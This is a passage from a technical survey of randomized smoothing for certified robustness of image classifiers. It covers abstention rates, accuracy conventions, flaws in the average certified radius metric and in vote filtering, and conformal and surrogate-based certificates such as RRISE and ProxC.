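PREDICT's guarantee holds for any number of copies. With fewer copies, it abstains more often instead of making more mistakes. The following figures are for $\alpha=0.001$ and an input where all votes go to two classes.

| Copies, $n$ | Votes needed for an answer | Chance of an answer at a vote share of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 9 percent |
| 1,000 | 553 | 99.9 percent |
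| 10,000 | 5,166 | practically 100 percent |

Lowering $\alpha$ also makes PREDICT abstain more often. With 100 copies and a vote share of 0.6, it answers in 46 percent of runs at $\alpha=0.05$, in 9 percent at 0.001 and in 0.1 percent at one in a million. The classifier $g$ has a definite class in all these cases, so PREDICT abstains only because the sample is too small to identify that class at the chosen level.

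An abstention rate therefore says little about a classifier unless we also know $n$ and $\alpha$.

### Three accuracy figures from one experiment

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, $\alpha=0.001$, and 100 copies per image. It gave the correct label for 65 percent of images and a wrong label for 23 percent, and abstained on 12 percent. The accuracy is 65 percent if abstentions count as errors, 74 percent if we leave them out, or 77 percent if they count as safe outcomes.

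| Copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Abstention as error | Answered inputs only | Abstention as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 23 | 12 | 65 | 74 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 4 | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 30 | 1 | 69 | 70 | 70 |

(All figures are percentages. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives an abstention rate of 4 percent for 10,000 copies, but the table there and the main text both give 1 percent.)

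More sampling raises the accuracy if abstentions count as errors and lowers it under the other two conventions, although $f$, $g$ and $\alpha$ stay the same. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which about 4 become correct answers and 7 become wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues note that $g$ was wrong on most of the images where PREDICT abstained with 100 copies. They conclude that using only 100 copies loses little accuracy, and it cuts the time per image from 15 seconds to 0.15.

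Which setting is better depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $c$, for instance because a person then has to look at the image. Counting abstentions as errors means $c=1$, and counting them as safe means $c=0$. The average loss per image is $0.23+0.12c$ with 100 copies and $0.30+0.01c$ with 10,000. These are equal at $c\approx0.64$, so the smaller sample is better if an abstention is less than about two thirds as bad as a wrong answer, even before we count the computing time.

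Accuracy on answered inputs doesn't correspond to any fixed penalty for abstaining, because its denominator changes with the abstention rate. A procedure can therefore raise it by abstaining on every uncertain input. One that answers a single easy image correctly and abstains on 9,999 others scores 100 percent. Reporting the correct, wrong and abstained shares separately avoids this problem, because readers can compute any of the three figures from them.

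### Forcing a system to abstain

The abstention rates of 12, 4 and 1 percent are averages over ordinary ImageNet photographs and don't apply to images an attacker has chosen. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius that leaves the top class with just over half the votes and gives one rival nearly all the rest. The certificate is still true because the prediction of $g$ doesn't change, but PREDICT abstains most of the time.

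If an input has a vote share of 0.9 at $\sigma=0.5$ and $f$ is a two-class linear classifier, the worst case of the radius theorem, the prediction of $g$ changes at a distance of 0.641. On the original input, PREDICT with 100 copies practically never abstains. After a perturbation of length 0.5, the vote share is 0.61, and PREDICT abstains in about 87 percent of runs. At length 0.6, the share is 0.53, and it abstains in more than 99 percent. With 10,000 copies, PREDICT would still return a class in nearly every run at length 0.6 but would almost always abstain at 0.64.

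Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a margin over its rivals. The formula for the worst-case vote share after a perturbation gives such a radius directly. If PREDICT needs a true vote share of $s$ to answer with probability 99 percent, it answers at least that often everywhere within

$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(s)\big).$$

For the input above, this radius is 0.28 with 100 copies, 0.53 with 1,000 and 0.61 with 10,000. It gets closer to 0.641 with more copies but never reaches it. Running PREDICT again after an abstention is no substitute for using more copies, because each new run adds another chance of a wrong answer, as it does with CERTIFY.

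A certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5 describes the smoothed classifier $g$, which never abstains but can't be evaluated exactly. A running system uses PREDICT instead, which can abstain. If an attacker perturbs one of the images counted in the 49 percent by less than 0.5, PREDICT will return the right class or abstain, except with probability at most $\alpha$. Certified accuracy doesn't measure how often it will abstain.

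For a classifier that can reject inputs, we may want to know how far an attacker must move an input to get a wrong answer and how far to get a refusal. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adds rejection of uncertain inputs to the smoothing framework and derives two radii for the resulting classifier.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

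Certified accuracy counts every abstention as a failure because its denominator is the whole test set. Abstaining can never raise it, so it is safer for comparing systems than accuracy among answered inputs. If certified accuracy is 49 percent, the other 51 percent of images include abstentions and correct labels with too small a certified radius as well as wrong labels, so 51 percent is not the error rate.

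Many papers also report the average certified radius, which is the mean of the radii that CERTIFY returns over the test set, with wrong labels and abstentions counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and both measures divide by the total number of test inputs, including abstentions.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the metric. They show that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach an arbitrarily high average, because its votes are unanimous and its certified radius grows without limit as the number of draws increases. They compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, using $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$. The first always returns the same class and is right on half the inputs, while the second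 is right on every input with a vote share of 0.9.

| Draws | Constant classifier | Classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking depends on the number of draws. With more than 200, the constant classifier scores higher, even though it is wrong half the time. At the usual 100,000, it would score about 1.9, compared with about 1.3 for the other classifier.

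This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1. At $\sigma=1$, raising the vote share of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius. On another input, raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. Training can therefore raise the average radius by making predictions on easy inputs even more stable at the expense of hard ones.

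Sun and colleagues tested this by discarding hard training images, sampling easy ones more often and training on noise chosen to make the easy ones harder. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, the average certified radius rose from 0.562 with ordinary noise training to 0.760, the highest of the seven methods they compared. Certified accuracy rose from 9.4 to 29.0 percent at radius 1.5 but fell from 68.7 to 59.3 percent at radius 0. The higher average reflects the gain at large radii but doesn't show the loss at small ones. Someone who expects only small perturbations would do better with the classifier that has the lower average.

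The average certified radius has influenced how researchers judge progress. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customized the base model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based that claim on the average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

They suggest two replacements. The first is the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, which no single classifier achieves at every radius. The second is the distribution, over the test set, of the share of each input's noisy copies that $f$ classifies correctly. The second is more informative about abstentions because it separates inputs where the correct class has nearly half of the votes from inputs where it has almost none. Certified accuracy and the average radius count both kinds of input as zero.

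### Classifiers that may reject an input

Researchers who build classifiers that can abstain often count abstaining under attack as a success. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) trains networks with extra "abstain" classes. It counts an attacked image as handled correctly if the network assigns it the original image's class or any abstain class. On CIFAR-10, using several abstain classes instead of one raised the share of images verified in this sense by more than 5 percent. The method computes bounds on the network's outputs instead of sampling noise, so it involves no $\alpha$.

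Counting rejections as successes makes sense if the purpose is to detect attacks, but the resulting score isn't comparable with certified accuracy in randomized smoothing. Because the possible attacks on an image include leaving it unchanged, a network that rejects an ordinary image and all its neighbours is scored as successful on that image. A network that rejects everything would score 100 percent while classifying nothing, whereas certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Baharlouei and colleagues guard against this by also reporting standard accuracy on unattacked images, and readers need both figures.

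*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) uses the same convention, defining robust error as a wrong answer without abstention. It also warns that a high abstention rate on natural inputs makes a classifier trivial and inaccurate. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove for a two-class problem that, under their measures of performance, greater robustness means worse performance on unperturbed inputs, whichever region the classifier abstains in.

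### Discarding individual votes

A system can also drop individual noisy copies on which $f$ has low confidence and count only the remaining votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that using vote shares among the retained copies in the radius formula can certify a ball in which the prediction changes.

Suppose the system discards nine in ten noisy copies, and one class gets 90 percent of the remaining votes. The ordinary formula gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$ for a share of 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy is both retained and assigned to that class is only 0.09.

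The radius theorem limits how much the probability of a fixed region can change when the centre of the noise moves. The copies that are retained and labelled "dog" form such a region. The theorem doesn't apply to the share of "dog" among retained copies, because that share is a ratio of two probabilities that both change when the centre moves.

#### A one-dimensional example

Khilji and colleagues give an example with one input coordinate, two classes and $\sigma=1$. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if the base classifier's confidence is above 0.9. The classifier is that confident in class 0 below $-1$ and in class 1 above $1$, so the filter discards copies between $-1$ and $1$. By symmetry, the filtered prediction changes at 0.

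For an input at $-0.1$, the probability that a copy is retained with class 0 is $\Phi(-0.9)\approx0.184$. For class 1 it is $\Phi(-1.1)\approx0.136$. Class 0 therefore has a share of $0.184/0.320\approx0.576$ among the retained votes, and the ordinary formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.576)\approx0.191 .$$

The true distance to a change of class is 0.1. For example, the prediction is class 1 at 0.01, which is only 0.11 from the input. These shares are exact, so drawing more noise samples or lowering $\alpha$ would not help.

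The gap can be much larger. If the filter keeps only copies below $-3$ or above 3, an input about 0.33 from the boundary has a retained share of 0.9 and a claimed radius of 1.28. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any retained share between one half and 1, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input, so the retained shares alone can't guarantee any positive radius. They are enough if the retained region is convex, such as a ball or a half-space, but a confidence filter usually keeps several separate regions.

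#### Certifying with joint probabilities

The repair is to use the probability that a copy is retained *and* gets a given class. Write $s_A$ for this joint probability for the predicted class and $s_B$ for the strongest rival. The filtered prediction is constant within

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(s_A)-\Phi^{-1}(s_B)\big).$$

In the one-dimensional example this is $\tfrac12(-0.9+1.1)=0.1$, which equals the true distance. In the example with nine copies in ten discarded, if a single rival class gets all the other retained votes, the joint probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01 and the radius is $0.49\sigma$ instead of $1.28\sigma$. The classifier stays the same, because dividing all the joint probabilities by the retention rate doesn't change which is largest.

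We keep the discarded copies in the denominator when computing confidence bounds. This repair needs no further runs of the network. Khilji and colleagues choose the class with a separate batch, as CERTIFY does, and then bound $s_A$ from below and $s_B$ from above. They bound $s_B$ in two ways and use the smaller result. One bound comes from the rivals' vote counts. The other uses the fact that a copy that is neither discarded nor assigned to the predicted class must belong to a rival. They allot a third of $\alpha$ to the bound on $s_A$ and a third to each bound on $s_B$, so the total failure probability is at most $\alpha$.

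*Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound that uses the discarded copies. Its system removes noise from each copy before classifying it and rejects copies on which the classifier is uncertain. The smoothed classifier built from the remaining votes doesn't itself reject inputs. On CIFAR-10, the method considerably improved accuracy on unattacked images without reducing robustness.

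Discarding votes is also harmless in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which protects against an attacker who can alter a small square of the image in any way. The base classifier sees one vertical strip at a time and may abstain. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and has 32 possible strips of width 4, and a patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 of them. An attacker can therefore take at most 8 votes from the leading class and add at most 8 to a rival, reducing the lead by at most 16. If the leading class has 20 votes, the runner-up has 3 and the classifier abstains on the other 9 strips, the lead of 17 is safe.

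The certificate depends on the number of votes, not on shares among the votes cast, so abstentions can't inflate it. The method also has no sampling error because it goes through every strip. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adding a confidence threshold for votes raised certified accuracy from 22.20 to 53.22 percent, with the best strip width for each version. Many MNIST strips are all black and would produce arbitrary votes without the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the gain was less than one point. The threshold also lets the classifier vote for several classes on one strip, which may explain part of the improvement.

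#### A released confidence filter

The substitution error also occurs in published software. Khilji and colleagues examined the image classifier released with AuditVotes, a certification method mainly for classifying graphs. The classifier discards noisy copies whose predictions have a confidence of 0.9 or less, and its code uses the number of retained copies as the denominator. They ran it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on the 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set modelled on the original, with $\sigma=0.25$, 10,000 draws and $\alpha=0.001$. The table gives the percentage of images assigned the correct class with a radius above 0.5.

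| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, shares among retained votes | 60.07 | 44.14 |
| Filtered, joint probabilities | 32.02 | 17.52 |
| No filter | 39.17 | 23.95 |

The released calculation makes the filter look like an improvement of 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but a valid calculation gives a drop of 7 points. On average, the filter kept only 49 percent of the noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and 35 percent on CIFAR-10.1.

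A lower valid figure doesn't by itself show that any particular claimed radius was false. To test this, Khilji and colleagues selected 128 images from CIFAR-10.1 without looking at the model's output and searched for perturbations that changed the filtered prediction. They then checked each candidate with 250,000 fresh noisy copies each of the original and perturbed images. For 12 of the 128 images, the prediction changed inside the radius implied by the retained shares, with a probability of at most 0.001 that any of these findings was due to chance. At the certificates' stated failure probability of 0.001, we would expect about 0.1 false certificates among 128 images. A better search might find more than 12, and the count doesn't estimate the rate in other datasets.

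Khilji and colleagues also tried nine confidence thresholds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using joint probabilities throughout. Using no filter worked best, and the same was true on the other 9,000 images. Another filter, designed to give larger radii under a different valid formula, also did slightly worse than no filter. At radius 0.2, it certified 892 of 2,000 images correctly, compared with 948 without filtering. Each result comes from a single trained network, and a network trained together with its filter might do better.

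## Certificates whose failure probability is taken over inputs

CERTIFY is slow because it estimates the vote share from scratch at every input, even after certifying a thousand similar images. *RRISE* (June 2026) points out that at 110 seconds per image, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

Some recent methods sample heavily in advance on a limited set of inputs, use the results to tune a model that needs little compute, and then handle each new input with one pass or a few dozen. The evidence about a new input comes mainly from other inputs, so the failure probability is taken over inputs.

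### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a model's errors on held-out inputs to bound its errors on new ones. Suppose a fast model predicts a vote share of $q$ at some input, and slow sampling gives $s$. The residual $e=q-s$ is positive if the model overestimates. We want an offset $\delta$ such that $q-\delta$ rarely exceeds $s$.

1. Set aside $M$ inputs that played no part in training, and compute the residual for each.
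2. Sort the residuals, and let $\delta$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\gamma)\rceil$ and $\gamma$ is the failure rate we are willing to accept.
3. For a new input, run only the cheap model and use $q-\delta$ in place of $s$.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means the $M$ held-out inputs and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not if the held-out images come from last year's camera and the new one comes from this year's.

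Under exchangeability, the new residual is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the ranking of all the residuals. It exceeds $\delta$ only if it ranks above place $k$, so

$$\Pr[e_{\text{new}}>\delta]\ \le\ \frac{M+1-k}{M+1}\ \le\ \gamma .$$

With $M=999$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the offset is the 990th smallest residual, and the new residual is larger only if it ranks among the top 10 out of 1,000. The argument holds even if the model is poor, though the offset will then be large. Reaching $\gamma=0.001$ requires at least 999 held-out inputs, because with fewer the rank given by the formula exceeds the number of residuals.

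This probability is an average over both the new input and the held-out set. For a $\delta$ computed from one particular set, the failure rate on new inputs may be somewhat above or below $\gamma$. In the example with 999 inputs, this rate averages 1 percent across held-out sets, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and it exceeds 1.5 percent for about 7 percent of them.

### Predicting the vote share with a surrogate

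The method in *RRISE* trains a surrogate network to predict, from a clean image, the share of its noisy copies that the base classifier $f$ would assign to each class. For each training image, the method measures these shares by running $f$ on 10,000 noisy copies. The surrogate starts as a copy of $f$, and training changes only its last layer.

Calibration then follows the recipe above. For each held-out input, the surrogate names a class $\hat c$ and predicts its share $q$. The method draws noisy copies of that input and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true share of $\hat c$, at level $\beta$. The residual is $q$ minus this bound, and the offset $\delta$ is the $k$-th smallest residual, or zero if that is negative. For a new input $x$, the system returns $\hat c$ and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q(x)-\delta)$, provided that $q(x)-\delta$ is above one half. The guarantee is

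$$\Pr\big[\,q(x)-\delta\le p_A(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\beta-\gamma .$$

The proof uses the lower bound $L$ that we would compute if we drew noisy copies of the new input as well. This bound exceeds the true share of $\hat c$ with probability at most $\beta$ at every input, and $q-\delta$ exceeds $L$ with probability at most $\gamma$ by the ranking argument. If neither happens, $q-\delta$ is at most the true share of $\hat c$, which is at most the vote share $p_A$. By the union bound, $q-\delta$ therefore exceeds $p_A$ with probability at most $\beta+\gamma$.

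Here $\beta$ concerns noise and $\gamma$ concerns inputs. The noise at the new input appears only in the proof, because the system draws none in use. After calibration, $q(x)$, $\delta$ and $p_A(x)$ are therefore fixed numbers. Running the system again on the same input gives the same bound, which is either valid every time or too high every time.

The method saves a lot of computation, but only over many inputs. On CIFAR-10, preparing the training data takes 500 million passes through $f$, so the method needs less computation than sampling 10,000 copies per input only after about 50,000 inputs. Compared with methods that stop sampling early, it needs less only after roughly 200,000 inputs.

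#### Two meanings of 0.25

In its main comparison, *RRISE* sets $\alpha=0.25$ for ordinary sampling and $\beta+\gamma=0.001+0.249=0.25$ for the surrogate, and describes these failure levels as matched. But ordinary sampling gives every input at least a 75 percent chance of a valid bound, while the surrogate may give a quarter of all inputs an invalid bound every time.

The errors also differ in size. For an input with a vote share of 0.9, a sampled bound at $\alpha=0.25$ with 10,000 draws is too high by more than 0.01 in only about one run in 30,000. The offset limits how often the surrogate's bound is too high, but it doesn't limit the size of the error.

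A failure level of 0.25 is far too high for most uses of a certificate, and lowering it shrinks the certified radius much more with the surrogate than with sampling. The following figures use the offsets that *RRISE* reports and assume the most favourable input, where the surrogate predicts a share of 1 or, with sampling, all 10,000 noisy copies get the same class.

| Failure level | Offset, CIFAR-10 | Largest radius, surrogate | Largest radius, sampling | Offset, CIFAR-100 |
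|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The radii are for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$. The allowed failure probability affects sampling only through its logarithm. For the surrogate, a lower failure probability requires an offset large enough to cover the surrogate's worst overestimates. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, the offset needed for a failure probability of 0.05 exceeds 0.5, which rules out every certificate.

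The certified accuracies in *RRISE* seem to ignore the offset. It reports 33.91 percent at radius 0 on CIFAR-100 for all four failure levels, although by its own definition the figure should be zero at the two strictest. For CIFAR-10 at the 0.01 level, we can work out the right figure from the paper's other results. The offset there is 0.40, so every certified input has a bound between 0.5 and 0.6. The paper reports that 65 percent of inputs have bounds between 0.5 and 0.75, and that the surrogate classifies 84 percent of those correctly. The certified accuracy is thus about 55 percent, compared with the 70.26 percent in the table.

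The main comparison at 0.25 probably has the same problem. There, an earlier surrogate method gets an offset of 0.98 on CIFAR-100, which rules out every certificate, yet its reported certified accuracy is 17.76 percent. The headline result, that the new surrogate comes within 0.84 percentage points of sampling, is therefore uncertain.

#### Inputs that receive a positive radius

*RRISE* states in a corollary that if $q(x)-\delta$ is above one half, then with probability at least $1-\beta-\gamma$ the surrogate's class is also the class of the smoothed classifier $g$ throughout the certified ball. The proof starts from an event that has probability $1-\beta-\gamma$ over all inputs, and then applies it only to inputs with a positive radius. It therefore doesn't support the natural reading that the certificates users receive hold with that probability. Failures may be more common among inputs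 with a positive radius, because overestimating the vote share is one way to get one.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a share of 0.45 for 92 percent of inputs and is exactly right. For the other 8 percent it predicts 0.99. It is right for half of these, but for the other half $f$ gives the surrogate's class a share of only 0.3 and another class 0.7. If we ignore sampling error and calibrate on a large set with $\gamma=0.05$, the offset is zero, because only 4 percent of the residuals are positive. The bound fails on 4 percent of inputs, within the 5 percent limit. But only the 8 percent with a prediction of 0.99 get a radius, and half of those certificates are for the wrong class.

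The proof does show that

$$\Pr\big[\text{positive radius and false certificate}\big]\ \le\ \beta+\gamma .$$

If a share $s$ of inputs get a positive radius, up to $(\beta+\gamma)/s$ of the certificates may be false. When $\beta+\gamma = 0.25$, up to half of the certificates may be false if half of the inputs are certified, and all of them may be false if only a quarter are. One fix is to choose a confidence threshold in advance, calibrate only on held-out inputs above it, and certify only new inputs above it. The guarantee then applies to that group. If nearly every input in the group gets a certificate, the guarantee is close to one about the certificates themselves.

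A more basic difficulty is that the certificate applies to $g$, but the running system predicts with the surrogate, an ordinary network that uses no noise in operation. If an attacker changes $x$ to some $x'$ inside the certified ball, $g$'s prediction stays the same, but the surrogate may well return another class, together with a positive radius. The calibration doesn't rule this out, because it covers inputs drawn like the held-out ones and an attacker chose $x'$. With CERTIFY, we could certify $x'$ itself, with the usual failure probability.

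### Approving inputs with one noisy copy

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), a method whose guarantee does cover attacked inputs. They call this guarantee marginal and contrast it with the pointwise guarantee of ordinary smoothing. ProxC approves or rejects an input at a radius $r$ chosen in advance, rather than computing a radius.

1. Run an ordinary smoothing certificate at radius $r$ on each of $n$ held-out inputs, typically 200 to 500. They need no labels.
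2. Add noise once to each of these inputs and record the base model's confidence in the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{uncertified inputs with confidence above }\lambda\}}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha_r .$$

4. For a new input, find the class by a majority vote over 50 noisy copies. Then draw one more copy and approve the input if the model's confidence in that class is above $\lambda$.

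Only inputs without a certificate can lead to a false approval, so step 3 counts only those. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new input is a failure too. This version of conformal calibration, called conformal risk control, limits an average loss instead of using a quantile of residuals.

The level in step 3 is stricter than the target $\alpha$:

$$\alpha_r=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

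An attacker may move the new input by up to $r$ to make approval more likely. The chance that one noisy copy passes the threshold is a probability over Gaussian noise, so the half-space argument behind the radius theorem applies. If this chance is $p$ at the original input, it is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$ after the attack. This function of $p$ is concave, so the bound also holds for averages over inputs. With $\alpha=0.05$, $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$, $\alpha_r$ is 1.6 percent, so an average chance of 1.6 percent on unattacked inputs can rise to at most 5 percent under attack.

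Larger radii need more held-out inputs. Even with no false approvals, the left-hand side in step 3 is $1/(n+1)$. At $r=0.75$ the level $\alpha_r$ is about 0.08 percent, so $n$ would have to be about 1,200. With 200 to 500 inputs, ProxC rejects everything at that radius.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet at $r=0.14$ and $\sigma=0.5$ with a 5 percent target.

| Method | Guarantee | Certified | Measured error | Passes per image |
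|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | Pointwise | 70.06% | not measured | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | Marginal | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | Marginal | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

In each row, 50 of the passes determine the class. Certification takes 1,950 passes with ordinary smoothing and one pass with ProxC alone. The fallback version applies the ordinary certificate to inputs that ProxC rejects, which were 39.9 percent of images. At $r=0.5$ this share rises to 75 percent, and the fallback version is only 1.3 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

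The fallback version certifies 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for ordinary smoothing. The extra 2.29 percentage points are exactly the measured error, that is, the images that ProxC certified and the ordinary certificate did not, so they are not an advantage.

An error in this sense isn't necessarily an input that someone could attack, because the ordinary certificate is conservative and some of the extra images may be stable. But 2.29 percent is closer to the limit than the 5 percent target suggests, because the level for unattacked images at this radius is $\alpha_r=2.7$ percent. When Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images directly, ProxC approved an attacked image with a changed prediction in an average of 1.91 percent of cases at radius 0 and 0.26 percent at radius 0.25. A stronger attack could raise these figures, but the average can't exceed 5 percent if the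 assumptions hold.

The guarantee covers one query per input. ProxC draws fresh noise for each query, so an attacker whose altered image has a 5 percent chance of approval would have a 64 percent chance of getting it approved at least once in 20 submissions. A service that allows repeated submissions would have to limit them or reuse an earlier rejection.

### Combining noise errors and input errors

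Both methods still use ordinary certificates or confidence bounds during calibration, and these can fail through bad luck with the noise. Suppose that noise causes a failure with probability at most $\beta$ at every input, and that the calibrated model causes one with probability $\gamma(x)$ at input $x$, where $\gamma(x)$ averages at most $\gamma$. The total failure probability is then at most

$$\beta+\gamma(x)\ \text{ at input } x,\qquad \beta+\gamma\ \text{ on average.}$$

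The sum is a valid limit only on average, because $\gamma(x)$ can be 1 at some inputs. Reducing $\beta$ to zero would not change this.

Zargarbashi and colleagues first treat the ordinary certificates as always correct, which gives a limit of 5 percent on the overall failure probability. If each certificate can fail with probability 0.001, adding that probability raises the limit to at most 5.1 percent, nearly all of which comes from variation between inputs.

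A more computationally intensive variant of ProxC uses 20,000 noisy copies to estimate how often each held-out input would pass the threshold. It allots a failure probability of $\delta/n$ to each of the $n$ inputs (here $\delta$ is a probability, not an offset). The variant picks a threshold with one set of noise samples and checks it with another, to avoid keeping the best of several tries on the same noise. If the check fails, it approves nothing, and a second check would need its own share of $\delta$.

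In the fallback version, certificates from the ordinary procedure keep their pointwise guarantee, because the procedure draws its own noise after ProxC has rejected the input. Certificates from ProxC have only the marginal guarantee. The output doesn't show which step approved an input, so whoever runs the system should record it.

#### Robust conformal prediction

A related method had a problem because it left noise errors out of the budget. Conformal prediction for classifiers returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, on average over inputs. Robust versions aim to keep this rate when an attacker moves the input by up to $r$. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, Gendler and colleagues combined conformal prediction with randomized smoothing in 2021, and Yan, Romano and Weng found problems with that method's validity in practice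 in 2024.

The method gives each label a score, averages the score over Gaussian noise, and relies on a limit to how much an attack can change this average. The original proof assumed the exact average, but a program can only estimate it from a finite number of noise samples, and the limit doesn't apply to the estimate.

Error in estimating the scores matters only because we have to compare the score of an attacked input with the score the original would have had. Without an attacker, the estimates are exchangeable as long as we estimate the scores of the held-out inputs and the new input in the same way, so the ranking argument works unchanged.

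Yan and colleagues corrected the guarantee by allowing for the sampling error and subtracting its failure probability from the total. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$. At $\beta=0.001$, the margin is 0.116 with 256 noise samples and 0.019 with 10,000. The corrected method widens its sets to allow for this margin, so using few samples now produces larger sets instead of an overstated guarantee.

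The basic version of ProxC avoids the correction at the new input because it does not estimate an average. It treats its single noisy copy as part of the random input, so the guarantee already accounts for the randomness of that draw.

### Failures concentrated in one group

As with any marginal guarantee, all the failures may occur in one small group of inputs. Suppose a calibrated method fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, all of them among the 500 photographs taken at night. Its failure rate is 1 percent overall but 20 percent at night. A pointwise guarantee at 1 percent would allow at most 5 failures on average among those 500 photographs.

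The measured differences are smaller than this but still noticeable. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that ProxC falsely approved 2.80 percent of all inputs, or 5.95 percent of those it approved. About 12 percent of its approvals for pictures of cats and deer were false. The error rate varied even more with confidence. It was 10 to 11 percent for inputs with a confidence between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold, and 0.1 percent for the most confident tenth. Users who can see the confidence can therefore judge a particular approval better than they could from the average rate alone.

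Choosing a separate threshold for each class would give each class its own guarantee. At radius 0.25, this needs at least 62 held-out inputs per class, or 620 for CIFAR-10 and 62,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. It would not give a guarantee for groups that nobody had defined.

#### When the inputs change

The group example also shows how a change in the inputs affects a marginal guarantee. If night photographs grow from 5 to 30 percent of inputs while the method stays the same, the failure rate rises from 1 to 6 percent. In general, if no kind of input becomes more than $w$ times as common as before,

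$$\Pr_{\text{new inputs}}[\text{failure}]\ \le\ w\cdot\Pr_{\text{old inputs}}[\text{failure}].$$

Here $w$ is 6. If a kind of input appears that was absent before, $w$ is infinite and the old failure rate puts no upper bound on the new one. An attacker can cause such a change by submitting only night photographs, without altering any pixels.

CERTIFY's $\alpha$ stays the same after any such change, but on darker or blurrier images CERTIFY may abstain more often, return smaller radii and certify more wrong classes.

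ProxC covers attacks of length up to $r$ on each input, as long as the original inputs still come from the old distribution, whereas *RRISE* assumes that the inputs the system receives are themselves like the held-out ones. Both methods can recover from a shift by recalibrating on recent inputs. This needs no labels, only the full sampling procedure on a few hundred inputs, but the guarantee doesn't hold until somebody notices the shift and recalibrates.

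### Replacing the noise samples with a formula

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) approximates how the network would respond to noise, without calibration or noisy copies of the input.

1. Run the network once on the clean input, and compute how its class scores respond to very small changes in the input.
2. Assume that the scores keep responding in this linear way under the full smoothing noise. They then follow a Gaussian distribution.
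3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 sets from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius as CERTIFY does.

The failure probability in the last step, $\eta=0.001$, covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, although it looks like the usual $\alpha$. With probability at least 0.999, the bound lies below the leading class's share in the approximation. The radius theorem requires a bound on the share of noisy inputs that $f$ assigns to the class, and more draws from the Dirichlet distribution don't bring the approximate share closer to this one.

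The paper proves a limit on the error of the third step when the scores vary little under noise, but this limit contains an unspecified constant and leaves out the error of the second step. It is stated in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Even a divergence of 0.01 allows the probability of an event to differ by up to 0.07. A valid bound on the vote share would have to subtract such a margin, but the algorithm doesn't.

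The linear assumption in the second step is strong. Its derivation requires small noise, but at $\sigma=0.5$ the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, while certified radii are around 1.
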